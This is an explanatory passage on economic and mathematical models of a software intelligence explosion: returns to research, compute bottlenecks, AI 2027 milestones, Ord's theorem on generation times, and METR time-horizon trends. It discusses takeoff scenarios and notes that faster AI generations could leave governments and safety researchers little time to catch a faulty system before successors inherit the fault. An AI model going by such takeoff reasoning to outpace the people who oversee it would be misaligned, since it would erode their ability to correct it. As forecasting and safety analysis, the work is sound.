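Better software lets the same chips do more AI work. If AI systems did the research behind those improvements, each improvement would let the existing chips run more AI researchers. Tom Davidson asked in a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving whether AI could bring explosive economic growth. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he modeled this feedback loop in a simulated economy where AI takes over research and other work task by task. His best guess was that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Later models focused on the research loop and on a few numbers that people could try to measure.

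### AI researchers in Jones's equation

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. If 10,000 chips can run 50,000 AI researchers, doubling A lets the same chips run 100,000. The amount of research labour is therefore

N = CA.

Ord puts this product into Jones's equation, dA/dt = gN^ψ A^φ, which gives

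dA/dt = gC^ψ A^(ψ + φ).

With computing power held constant, the feedback exponent p is ψ + φ, and the returns to research, r, are ψ/(1 − φ). The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is, because both conditions mean that ψ is greater than 1 − φ.

Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution with computer hardware. Using software efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that the result is a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling A less than doubles the labour.

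Ord's paper uses r for the feedback exponent, while *Estimating Idea Production* uses it for the returns to research, as here. The two quantities are easy to confuse because they cross 1 together, but they differ at all other values. If ψ is 1, returns of 3.5 correspond to an exponent of 1.71, and each doubling takes 0.61 times as long as the last. Mistaking 3.5 for the exponent would give 0.18 instead. The meaning of φ also varies between papers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses φ for the rate at which software research gets harder, a quantity written as 1 − φ in Jones's equation.

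### Estimates of the returns to research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for four kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. They took efficiency gains from earlier studies and measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. SAT solvers, in the third row, check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The doubling times for authors follow from the growth rates that Erdil and his co-authors used.

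| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

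All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is also the least well supported, since it comes from one sentence in another paper's abstract, which says that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Erdil and his co-authors combined this statement with the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

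Each row also uses only one observation, the total gain over the whole period. The method starts with a range of possible values centred on 1, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrows it using that observation. It gives an interval even when there are far too few data to show whether Jones's equation applies.

Computer chess has much better data. Stockfish's developers published 255 usable measurements of the open-source program's strength between 2013 and 2024, and recorded how many tests of proposed changes they ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, when they fitted the full equation. At that value each doubling takes about 6 per cent longer than the last. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out returns above 1. It also depends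 on the assumption that testing caused the progress, although the developers may have run more tests when the program looked especially promising.

None of these fields is language modelling. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models still fall on both sides of 1, and the measures of research effort and progress behind them are very imperfect. One likely error is that counting authors leaves out the computing power available for experiments, which grew substantially every year. If that growth produced part of the progress, the estimates are too high for a future in which the number of researchers grows but the supply of chips does not.

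*GATE* uses a default value of about 1.25 for the returns for software, r. This is ψ, set to 0.4, divided by the rate at which research gets harder, set to 0.32. The second number is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, and raising it by only a quarter would bring r down to 1. The published calibration is also inconsistent, because the next calculation, which sets the overall pace of software progress, uses a ψ of 0.14, which would make r 0.44.

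### An r of 1.2

Daniel Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the loop could accelerate. Davidson's estimate of r starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. He roughly doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raises it further to account for improvements made after the main training run. He then lowers it because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power, which AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not have, and because the difficulty of finding further improvements may rise faster than before. His median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

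These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and they depend heavily on judgement. If all values in his range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the probability that r is above 1 is 58 per cent.

Suppose r is 1.2 and there is no duplicated effort, so ψ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, and there is twice as much labour to do it. The interval ratio, d/s, is 1.78/2, or 0.89. The time to the limit is about nine times the length of the first doubling, compared with twice in the 1990s version, where research never got harder. If the first doubling takes six months, the limit is 4.6 years away instead of one. With ψ at 0.5 and the same r and first doubling, it is almost nine years away.

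| r | Interval ratio q with ψ = 1 | Limit, in first doublings | Interval ratio q with ψ = 0.5 | Limit, in first doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | none | 1.09 | none |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 | 0.94 | 17.8 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| 3.54 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 0.78 | 4.5 |

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. When AI takes over research, the number of researchers might jump from a few thousand people to millions of AI copies. Suppose this makes progress eight times faster, cutting the doubling time from six months to about three weeks. With an r of 1.2 and no duplication, efficiency would then double ten times, a thousandfold gain, in under five months.

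If r is 0.8, there is no limit date, and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. But the same ten doublings take only about 18 months, compared with five years at the old pace. So even someone certain that r is below 1 would need to know the size of the initial jump to judge how much AI could change within a year or two.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated both effects in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI can do all the work of AI research. It draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 and r from Davidson's range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also set a ceiling on software, between 6 and 16 years of progress away at recent rates, and made returns fall as software approached it, so efficiency stays finite whatever the value of r.

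They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into the same period. The second outcome requires both fast growth and a high ceiling. Most of the simulations therefore show a burst of progress that ends, and many of those bursts are large.

The percentages are only as reliable as the input ranges. Nobody has observed the jump from human researchers to fully automated ones, and the ceiling is a guess about algorithms that nobody has invented. The simulation still shows which guesses matter. A critic who accepts an r of 1.2 can predict a much smaller burst by arguing for a low ceiling or a small initial speed-up, without showing that returns are below 1.

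### Several sectors at once

The threshold r = 1 applies to software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix to *Estimating Idea Production* works out the case where a growing economy reinvests its output and the accumulated capital also does the research. Growth then heads for a limit date if r + α is above 1, where α is the power to which output depends on capital. If α were 0.7, an r of 0.4 would be enough. This explains why the estimate for the American economy in the previous section, with an r of 0.32 and an α of 2/3, came out so close to the boundary.

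*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) generalised the condition to a network of sectors, in which better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive. The condition is met if all the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector does so alone.

In the simplest example, AI does the research in both software and chips, and AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency and chip performance. Suppose the returns are 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Doubling AI labour eventually produces 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in chip performance, which together make 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Because this is more than one doubling, the two sectors together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

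Past progress in chips suggests returns far above 0.5, since the d of 1.14 for transistor density corresponds to an r of about 5. This calculation implies that adding chip research makes acceleration much easier, but it omits the time needed to manufacture each new generation of chips.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens. A million extra researchers with no extra chips could have many more ideas, but they would have to test them on the same computers. The equation above includes computing power C only because it runs the researchers. If experiments need it too, doubling the number of researchers may produce much less than twice as much research.

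How much less depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might plan more carefully, write more efficient code, or learn more from small models. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus used for computing and labour in the whole economy. When σ is 0, thinking and computing are useful only in fixed proportions. Below 1, there is a limit to what extra thinking can add, and at 1 or above there is none. The table assumes that the two inputs start out equally important and that labour is multiplied while computing power stays the same.

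| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 330 times | unlimited |

A ceiling on research effort rules out a limit date, because each improvement still gets harder and effort can no longer increase enough to compensate. At 0.9, however, the ceiling is so high that a great deal could happen before research effort reaches it.

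Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of research staff and computing changed as their relative cost changed. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour could replace computing very easily. Their second was −0.10, which is effectively zero because σ cannot be negative in the model.

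The two estimates use different units of computing. The first uses an ordinary calculation. Calculations became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies bought many more of them per researcher, as a firm would if computing were a good substitute for researchers. The second uses an experiment close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. The companies did not replace experiments with staff, so in this version experiments and researchers seem to be needed together.

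The disagreement is therefore about how AI research works, and more data of the same kind might not resolve it. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, researchers can run thousands of small tests, and better software reduces the compute each test needs. In that case, the first estimate is closer to the truth. If important discoveries appear only in full-size models, a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of useful experiments, however efficient the small ones become.

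Reading either number as a fact about technology is also problematic. The companies bought more computing partly because investors gave them much more money and larger models kept working better, and they would probably have done so even if the price of computing had stayed the same. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments, and a direct one would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Even that would cover only modest changes, while the forecasts concern a thousandfold increase in labour.

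The chess estimate used the number of tests to measure research effort, so it describes what happens when experiments increase. It cannot show how quickly Stockfish would have improved if its developers had thought a hundred times faster but run the same number of tests.

### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, turned these ideas into a series of dated events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote its takeoff forecast, which covers the period after AI can do all the coding in AI research. They defined four milestones rather than calculating one smooth curve. They estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next if computing power did not increase, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

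| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of AI research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | all the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all the work of the best AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best people | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
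| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task, far better than the best people | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

Each gap between milestones is about five times as long as the one before when measured in human work, but the calendar gaps shrink from five months to three and then to one. These are fairly close to the 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months implied by the other columns if the speed-up rises smoothly between milestones.

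Readers can check this version of the old argument step by step. The gaps shrink because the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty. After the first step, the speed-up grows 10-fold and then 8-fold, while the work grows about 5-fold each time. If the speed-up had also grown 5-fold at every step, to 125 and then 625, all three gaps would have lasted between four and a half and five months. The acceleration in the later steps therefore depends on the ratio between the speed-ups and the amounts of work, both of which Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate largely by judgement, with wide uncertainty.

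Suppose the computing-power objection is right and experiments limit the speed-up to 16, the ceiling in the earlier table for an elasticity of 0.8. The 19 years of work would then take 14 months, and the 95 years would take almost six years. The gaps would grow in calendar time as well as in human work. Even so, a century of research would take only a little more than seven years.

AI 2027 ends after four milestones, so its own figures give no limit date, and the question of whether infinitely many intervals add up to a finite time doesn't arise. The forecast requires the gaps to shrink only three times, counting the long human-only gap that came before, which is a much weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's endless halving.

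At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the forecast's methods with the AI Futures Model. It predicted the full automation of coding roughly three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. They use it to examine whether each doubling of AI's research taste would take less time than the last even if computing power stayed the same, which is the condition that q is below 1 applied to research taste. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so it would make scarce chips less of a limit, though nobody knows how far taste can improve.

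The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, partly reversed the earlier delay. Kokotajlo brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Within a year, the forecast had moved three years later and then eighteen months earlier, so it is a rough guide at best. However, the revisions mostly affect when the series of transitions starts, and the gaps between transitions could shrink just as quickly after a later start.

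### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) describe a different order of events in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the first type, AI improves only its own software. In the second, AI also designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots do everything needed to produce more chips, including building the factories and supplying them with materials and power.

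Each type contains more feedback than the one before, so in this respect the third is the hardest to stop. Even if software returns are below 1, progress could still accelerate once better chips, and then more chips, add to the supply of AI labour. A ceiling on software would not end the process either.

It is also the slowest to start, because a better chip takes months to manufacture and install and a new factory takes years to build. If AI improves software first, as Yudkowsky expected, the quickest transitions could come first and the slower ones later, the opposite of the order in AI 2027.

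Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, r is 1.2, and software reaches its ceiling after ten doublings. The ten doublings take a little over three years in total, and the last takes about nine weeks. A curve fitted to them would put the limit date 17 months after the tenth. But if the next doubling has to come from new chips and takes two years, that date will pass before the doubling is finished. The intervals might then shrink again, starting from two years instead of six months, as AI got better at designing chips and building factories.

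## How short each round of improvement can become

A new model takes months to train and a new chip factory takes years to build. Extra AI researchers may not be able to shorten either wait by much. In his August 2026 paper, Ord focuses on such delays and asks how the length of each round of improvement must change for growth to reach infinity by a fixed date. He concludes that this is harder to achieve than the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^p, implies.

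### Adding up the time for each gain

Ord begins with smooth growth, but he lets the speed of progress be any function of capability instead of only a power:

dA/dt = f(A).

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

On a graph of 1/f(A), this is the area under the curve. There is a limit date if and only if that area is finite. Ord adds that f(A) must stay above zero at every level, because a process that stalls at any level never gets past it.

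For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the area is 1. For f(A) = A it is infinite, since every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. Kurzweil's A log A lies between them and also has no limit date. Neither does A log A log(log A), which makes A grow faster still, as a triple exponential, and Ord can extend this list forever. But raising the last factor in any of these functions to a power even slightly above 1 produces a limit date. Moravec had found the same threshold by 2003. The table shows how long each doubling takes on either side of this threshold.

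| Doubling | f(A) = A log A | f(A) = A (log A)² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All doublings from 2 onward | infinite | 1.44 |

In both columns the interval ratio q rises toward 1. A constant ratio below 1 guarantees a limit date, but a ratio that rises toward 1 may or may not produce one.

The area also depends on every level of capability up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can determine it. Suppose that progress follows A² until capability has grown a thousandfold, and that capability then grows by a constant percentage. Someone who measured the first nine doublings would find perfect hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of 2, even though there would be no limit date. Ord accepts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. The same caution applies to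 the previous section's estimates of returns to research, which all come from the past few decades of software.

In smooth models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no limit date falls in a very narrow band. Ord thinks growth could fall in this band if AI researchers learn a little from one another, which is Kurzweil's network argument with researchers in place of Internet users. He admits that some duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of it. The band is much wider when improvement happens in rounds.

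### Improvement in rounds

The generation time is the calendar time for one round of improvement, in which an AI company finds improvements, trains a model that includes them, and puts the model to work on the next set. A round might last months or years. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away also builds up in rounds, but each lasts only about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to hear, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough.

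If every generation takes the same time, there can be no limit date, however large the gains, just as there was none when Bellina and colleagues moved their milestone model forward in fixed steps. If capability A starts at 1 and each one-year round adds A², A has 209 digits after ten years. The smooth equation dA/dt = A² would have reached infinity after one year, but with yearly rounds A grows only as a double exponential.

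A limit date therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. By Ord's theorem, there is a limit date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound from round to round.

Suppose the generation times have a finite total and capability eventually passes every level. For any given level, some round takes capability past it, and that round finishes before that total time has passed. Capability therefore passes every level before one fixed date. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability never rises above some bound, it stays finite even after infinitely many rounds.

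Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two examples. In the first, each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, and if the first round takes a year, the nth takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one round, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the total time in years, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Filling ten years takes 12,367 rounds, and filling twenty takes about 272 million. Every date arrives after a finite number of rounds, so there is no limit date.

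In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, slightly less than 1/n, and adds only 1/n to capability. The times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up without limit, so capability becomes infinite at the end of that period. Progress before then is very slow. After 18 years and some 272 million rounds, capability has risen by 20 points. It gains its thousandth point less than two days before the end.

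The two processes prove Ord's point about what produces a limit date. They also show how little we can infer from a limit date about the years before it, because anyone alive during that century would find the first process, which has no limit, far more dramatic.

### Why shrinking doubling times prove little

Forecasters usually report doubling times, not generation times. The doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in the round. It can fall because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more, but only shorter rounds can lead to a limit date.

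Suppose every round takes exactly a year. The first contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then six weeks, and a chart with one point per year would look like the computer designers' series, heading for zero. After four years, capability is about 33,000 times its starting value. But each round still takes a year, so there is no limit date. The designers completed only one doubling at each speed, whereas here the number of doublings doubles whenever the doubling time halves, so each round still fills a year. A doubling time that falls toward zero therefore establishes that growth is faster than exponential, but not that there is a limit date.

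### A floor under every round

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and any minimum removes the limit date.

Suppose that the first round takes two years, that each round doubles capability, and that 5 per cent of the work cannot go any faster. The other 95 per cent takes half as long in each new round. Rounds then shrink toward a minimum of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

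| Round | Length with no floor | Length with the floor | Time since the start, with the floor | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12.6 months | 37 months | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 44 months | 8 |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 2.6 months | 50 months | 32 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 1.2 months | 58 months | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1.2 months | 70 months | about 1 million |

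Without the floor on round length, infinitely many rounds fit into 48 months. The floor removes that limit, and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. At ten doublings a year, capability still rises about a thousandfold annually, and the tenth doubling arrives less than ten months later than it would without the floor. Critics who show that some step cannot be hurried therefore refute the limit date, but their finding may make little difference to how much progress to expect over the next five years.

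The outcome depends on how high the floor is. If the generation time starts at two years, a floor of three months allows it to halve three times, and a floor of one day allows it to halve nine times.

### Training runs, factories and signals

Feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, the loop takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips with extreme ultraviolet light, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for improvements to the scaffold, the program that gives a model instructions and tools.

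A loop that takes seconds does not remove the floor. An AI system that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will find some improvements, but Ord expects it to run out of them soon if the model inside never changes. The relevant generation time is that of the loop that can keep producing gains.

For software, that probably includes training new models from scratch. Tom Davidson examined this delay for the research organisation Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Training a leading model took about three months at the time, and successive leading models came one to two years apart.

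His first argument is that a company can use some of its progress to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Davidson's median estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. A sixth doubling could be used to halve the training run, so that the whole round takes half as long. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration about 20 per cent slower. In a far more explosive case, where a single doubling of efficiency doubles the pace of research, the need to shorten training raises the requirement from one doubling to two.

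Davidson's second approach was a simulation that starts when AI takes over all AI research, with software efficiency doubling roughly every month. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
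| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a far bigger effect than 20 per cent. The first argument assumes companies have been shortening their training runs all along as research sped up, while the simulation assumes automation arrives suddenly, when runs are still long. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools or ways of running a model more cheaply, need no retraining and take effect at once. Forethought allows that these could be enough for a very fast explosion.

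All these figures are times to infinity, so the simulation sets no minimum length for a round of improvement. It adds training to the existing model continuously, so nobody has to wait for a run to finish. The first argument assumes companies can halve the training run as often as they like. Seven halvings would bring a 100-day run to under a day, and at some point the halving has to stop, as Ord expects. Davidson's conclusion that retraining does not prevent acceleration is compatible with Ord's conclusion that a minimum training time prevents a limit date.

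The first argument also holds only if more chips working side by side can always finish a run sooner. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), explains why this fails for some calculations. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes one processor 1,023 steps. 512 processors can do it in ten steps by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. A million processors would still need ten, because each step uses the results of the last. Extra processors hardly help with other problems, such as calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, because each moment depends on the one before. The longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time for any calculation. Training a model contains such a chain, since each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one.

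Faster processors can shorten every step in the chain, up to a physical limit. Sandberg puts that limit, for computers made of ordinary molecules, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each switching element. Above that rate, the energy involved would break the chemical bonds. Computers in 2018 were about 100,000 times slower, which is roughly 17 doublings of speed. The two-year designers of the 1990s would have completed 17 doublings within four years and then stopped, unless they found a way to compute with something other than molecules.

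Signals, by contrast, cannot get much faster, because they already travel at or near the speed of light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer with a faster cycle has to be smaller to keep its parts in sync. A message through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to get halfway round the world, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as more than a day.

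Physical work is slower still. Sandberg notes that many machines take longer to respond to a command the larger they are, and that faster sensors gather less signal per reading. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each. Fast computation therefore favours small devices close to what they act on, unlike chip factories.

A signal delay of a tenth of a second and a two-year building project both rule out a limit date, but the signal delay still lets a two-year round halve 29 times. Training and manufacturing would stop rounds from shortening well before the speed of light did.

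### Ceilings, and the shape of an explosion

Capability may also reach a ceiling, and Ord distinguishes several that writers tend to merge. The highest is the limit of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The next is the limit of what a given stock of resources allows. Our sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow. Silicon chips may also fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. A system might lack training data for some skills, especially those people cannot put into words. Flaws in the first AI in the series could also stop progress before it reaches any of these limits.

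Forecasts of what follows an intelligence explosion often assume that the resulting systems will be close to perfectly rational. That follows only if improvement ends at the highest possible level. If it can end at a lower one, explosions that start from different systems may end at different levels.

Given a minimum generation time and a maximum capability, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows and capability levels off near its maximum.

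In the worked example, the rounds get shorter mostly during the first five doublings. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the remaining fifteen doublings, and so most of the gain, would come at a nearly constant pace.

The steady phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord finds this quite plausible but does not derive it. If each round added the same amount, capability would rise in a straight line. If larger populations of AI researchers got more done in every round, growth would keep accelerating even with the rounds at their minimum length.

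### How the measure can make a singularity

Nobody agrees on what A should measure, but Ord shows that only some changes of scale matter. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, so whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale. Taking logarithms does not change a limit date, however. If A = 1/(1 − t), both A and its logarithm become infinite at t = 1, although the logarithm is only 13.8 when t is a millionth of a unit below 1. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and similar measures always give the same limit date.

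Other pairs of measures show different trends for the same system. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months, 40 after another two and a half, and 80 after about another five weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At ten months the number becomes infinite, as in a speed explosion, but only because the system, improving at a steady rate, has stopped failing at those tasks.

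Ord describes this with a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this singularity, unlike the one at the centre, came from their choice of coordinates. A singularity in the number of tasks per failure is like the one at the horizon, because it disappears when we plot the success rate instead.

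He applies the warning to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures, and it could become infinite for routine computer work while the system still learned slowly from new experience or lacked creativity. An infinite time horizon also would not make rounds of research short, because it measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works. Even unlimited computational efficiency might leave a system weak in fields where programs can't check answers, since much recent progress has come from training on answers that they can check.

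So only one of the theorem's two conditions, the one about capability, depends on how intelligence is measured. Generation times are lengths of calendar time on any scale of intelligence, which is a good reason to track them. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their training cycles take.

### Delay, chance and a steady speed-up

Two months after Ord's paper, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a matching result with a different method in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their main model, ideas arrive at random, each multiplies capability, and every gain makes the next idea come sooner. The condition for a limit date is the same as in the smooth models, because each new idea speeds up research as soon as it arrives. When they added a fixed delay, however short, before improvements could help with research, there was no longer a limit date.

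Generation time is how long a discovery takes to lead to better research. This definition answers a possible objection to Ord, that research has no clear rounds. A large population of AI researchers might produce a discovery every second, so the gap between discoveries could shrink toward zero. The generation time need not be that short, just as human generations last decades even though someone is born every fraction of a second.

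Growth in the delayed model remains double exponential because, in the long run, the total number of doublings so far grows by a factor of r, the returns to research, with each delay. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the value Li and colleagues use for illustration, ten doublings would become about 14 three months later and 37 after a year. Ord's steady phase leaves out this case, in which more researchers achieve more in every round.

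Randomness also restricts how accurately anyone could predict the date of the limit, even with perfect knowledge of the model. Li and colleagues prove that the uncertainty stays a fixed fraction of the time remaining. By their figures, if each idea doubles capability, the typical error is about 37 per cent of that time, which is more than four months when the expected date is a year away and 11 days when it is a month away. If each idea adds only 1 per cent, the error is about 4 per cent.

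Ord concedes that his classification depends on what happens as capability goes to infinity, which no real process will reach. He hopes the categories remain useful over a finite range, as similar ones do in computer science, but says this is not guaranteed.

He also warns against treating the lack of a limit date as reassurance. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up never increases. The interval ratio would be exactly 1, but a measure that used to double every two years would double every ten and a half weeks and rise 32-fold in a year. Governments and safety researchers who kept to their old pace would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem in one model before the next replaced it. A fault in one AI system could pass through several generations of successors before anyone found it.

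## What AI progress has shown so far, 2024–2026

By the end of 2026, several organisations had published measurements of AI progress covering two years or more. The two best-known series fit a single change of pace, in 2024, and one company's figures may show another in late 2025. If the doubling time falls once and then stays the same, growth is still exponential, at a faster rate, and there is no limit date. Progress would approach a limit date only if the doubling time kept falling, and even that would not be enough if each round of improvement took as long as before.

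### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizons, using a 50 per cent success rate in its main series. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found three doubling times, depending on the first year of data. The last column of the table comes from an invented series, in which the horizon doubles once a year from 2019 to 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025.

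| Data starting in | Doubling time found by METR | Average doubling time in the invented series |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 122 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 91 days |

METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later, but a single change of pace could produce this pattern without continuing acceleration. The invented series changes pace only once and has almost the same averages. Because the periods overlap, fast growth in 2024 and 2025 lowers all three averages, with the largest effect on the shortest period.

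In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The correction hardly affects the trend. In the invented series, cutting the final value by a fifth lengthens the last doubling time from 91 days to 95. A larger problem was that the best systems had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure properly, so by May METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

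On 20 November, METR published a new version of its time-horizon series in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months and reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

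The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January. The tasks changed, so this does not establish that progress slowed, but the figures show no sign of the continuing fall that a limit date would require. If each doubling since January had taken 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling time would have been under two months by November.

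Time horizons are also a poor guide to when the research loop will close. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) looked for other measures because nobody knows how long a time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

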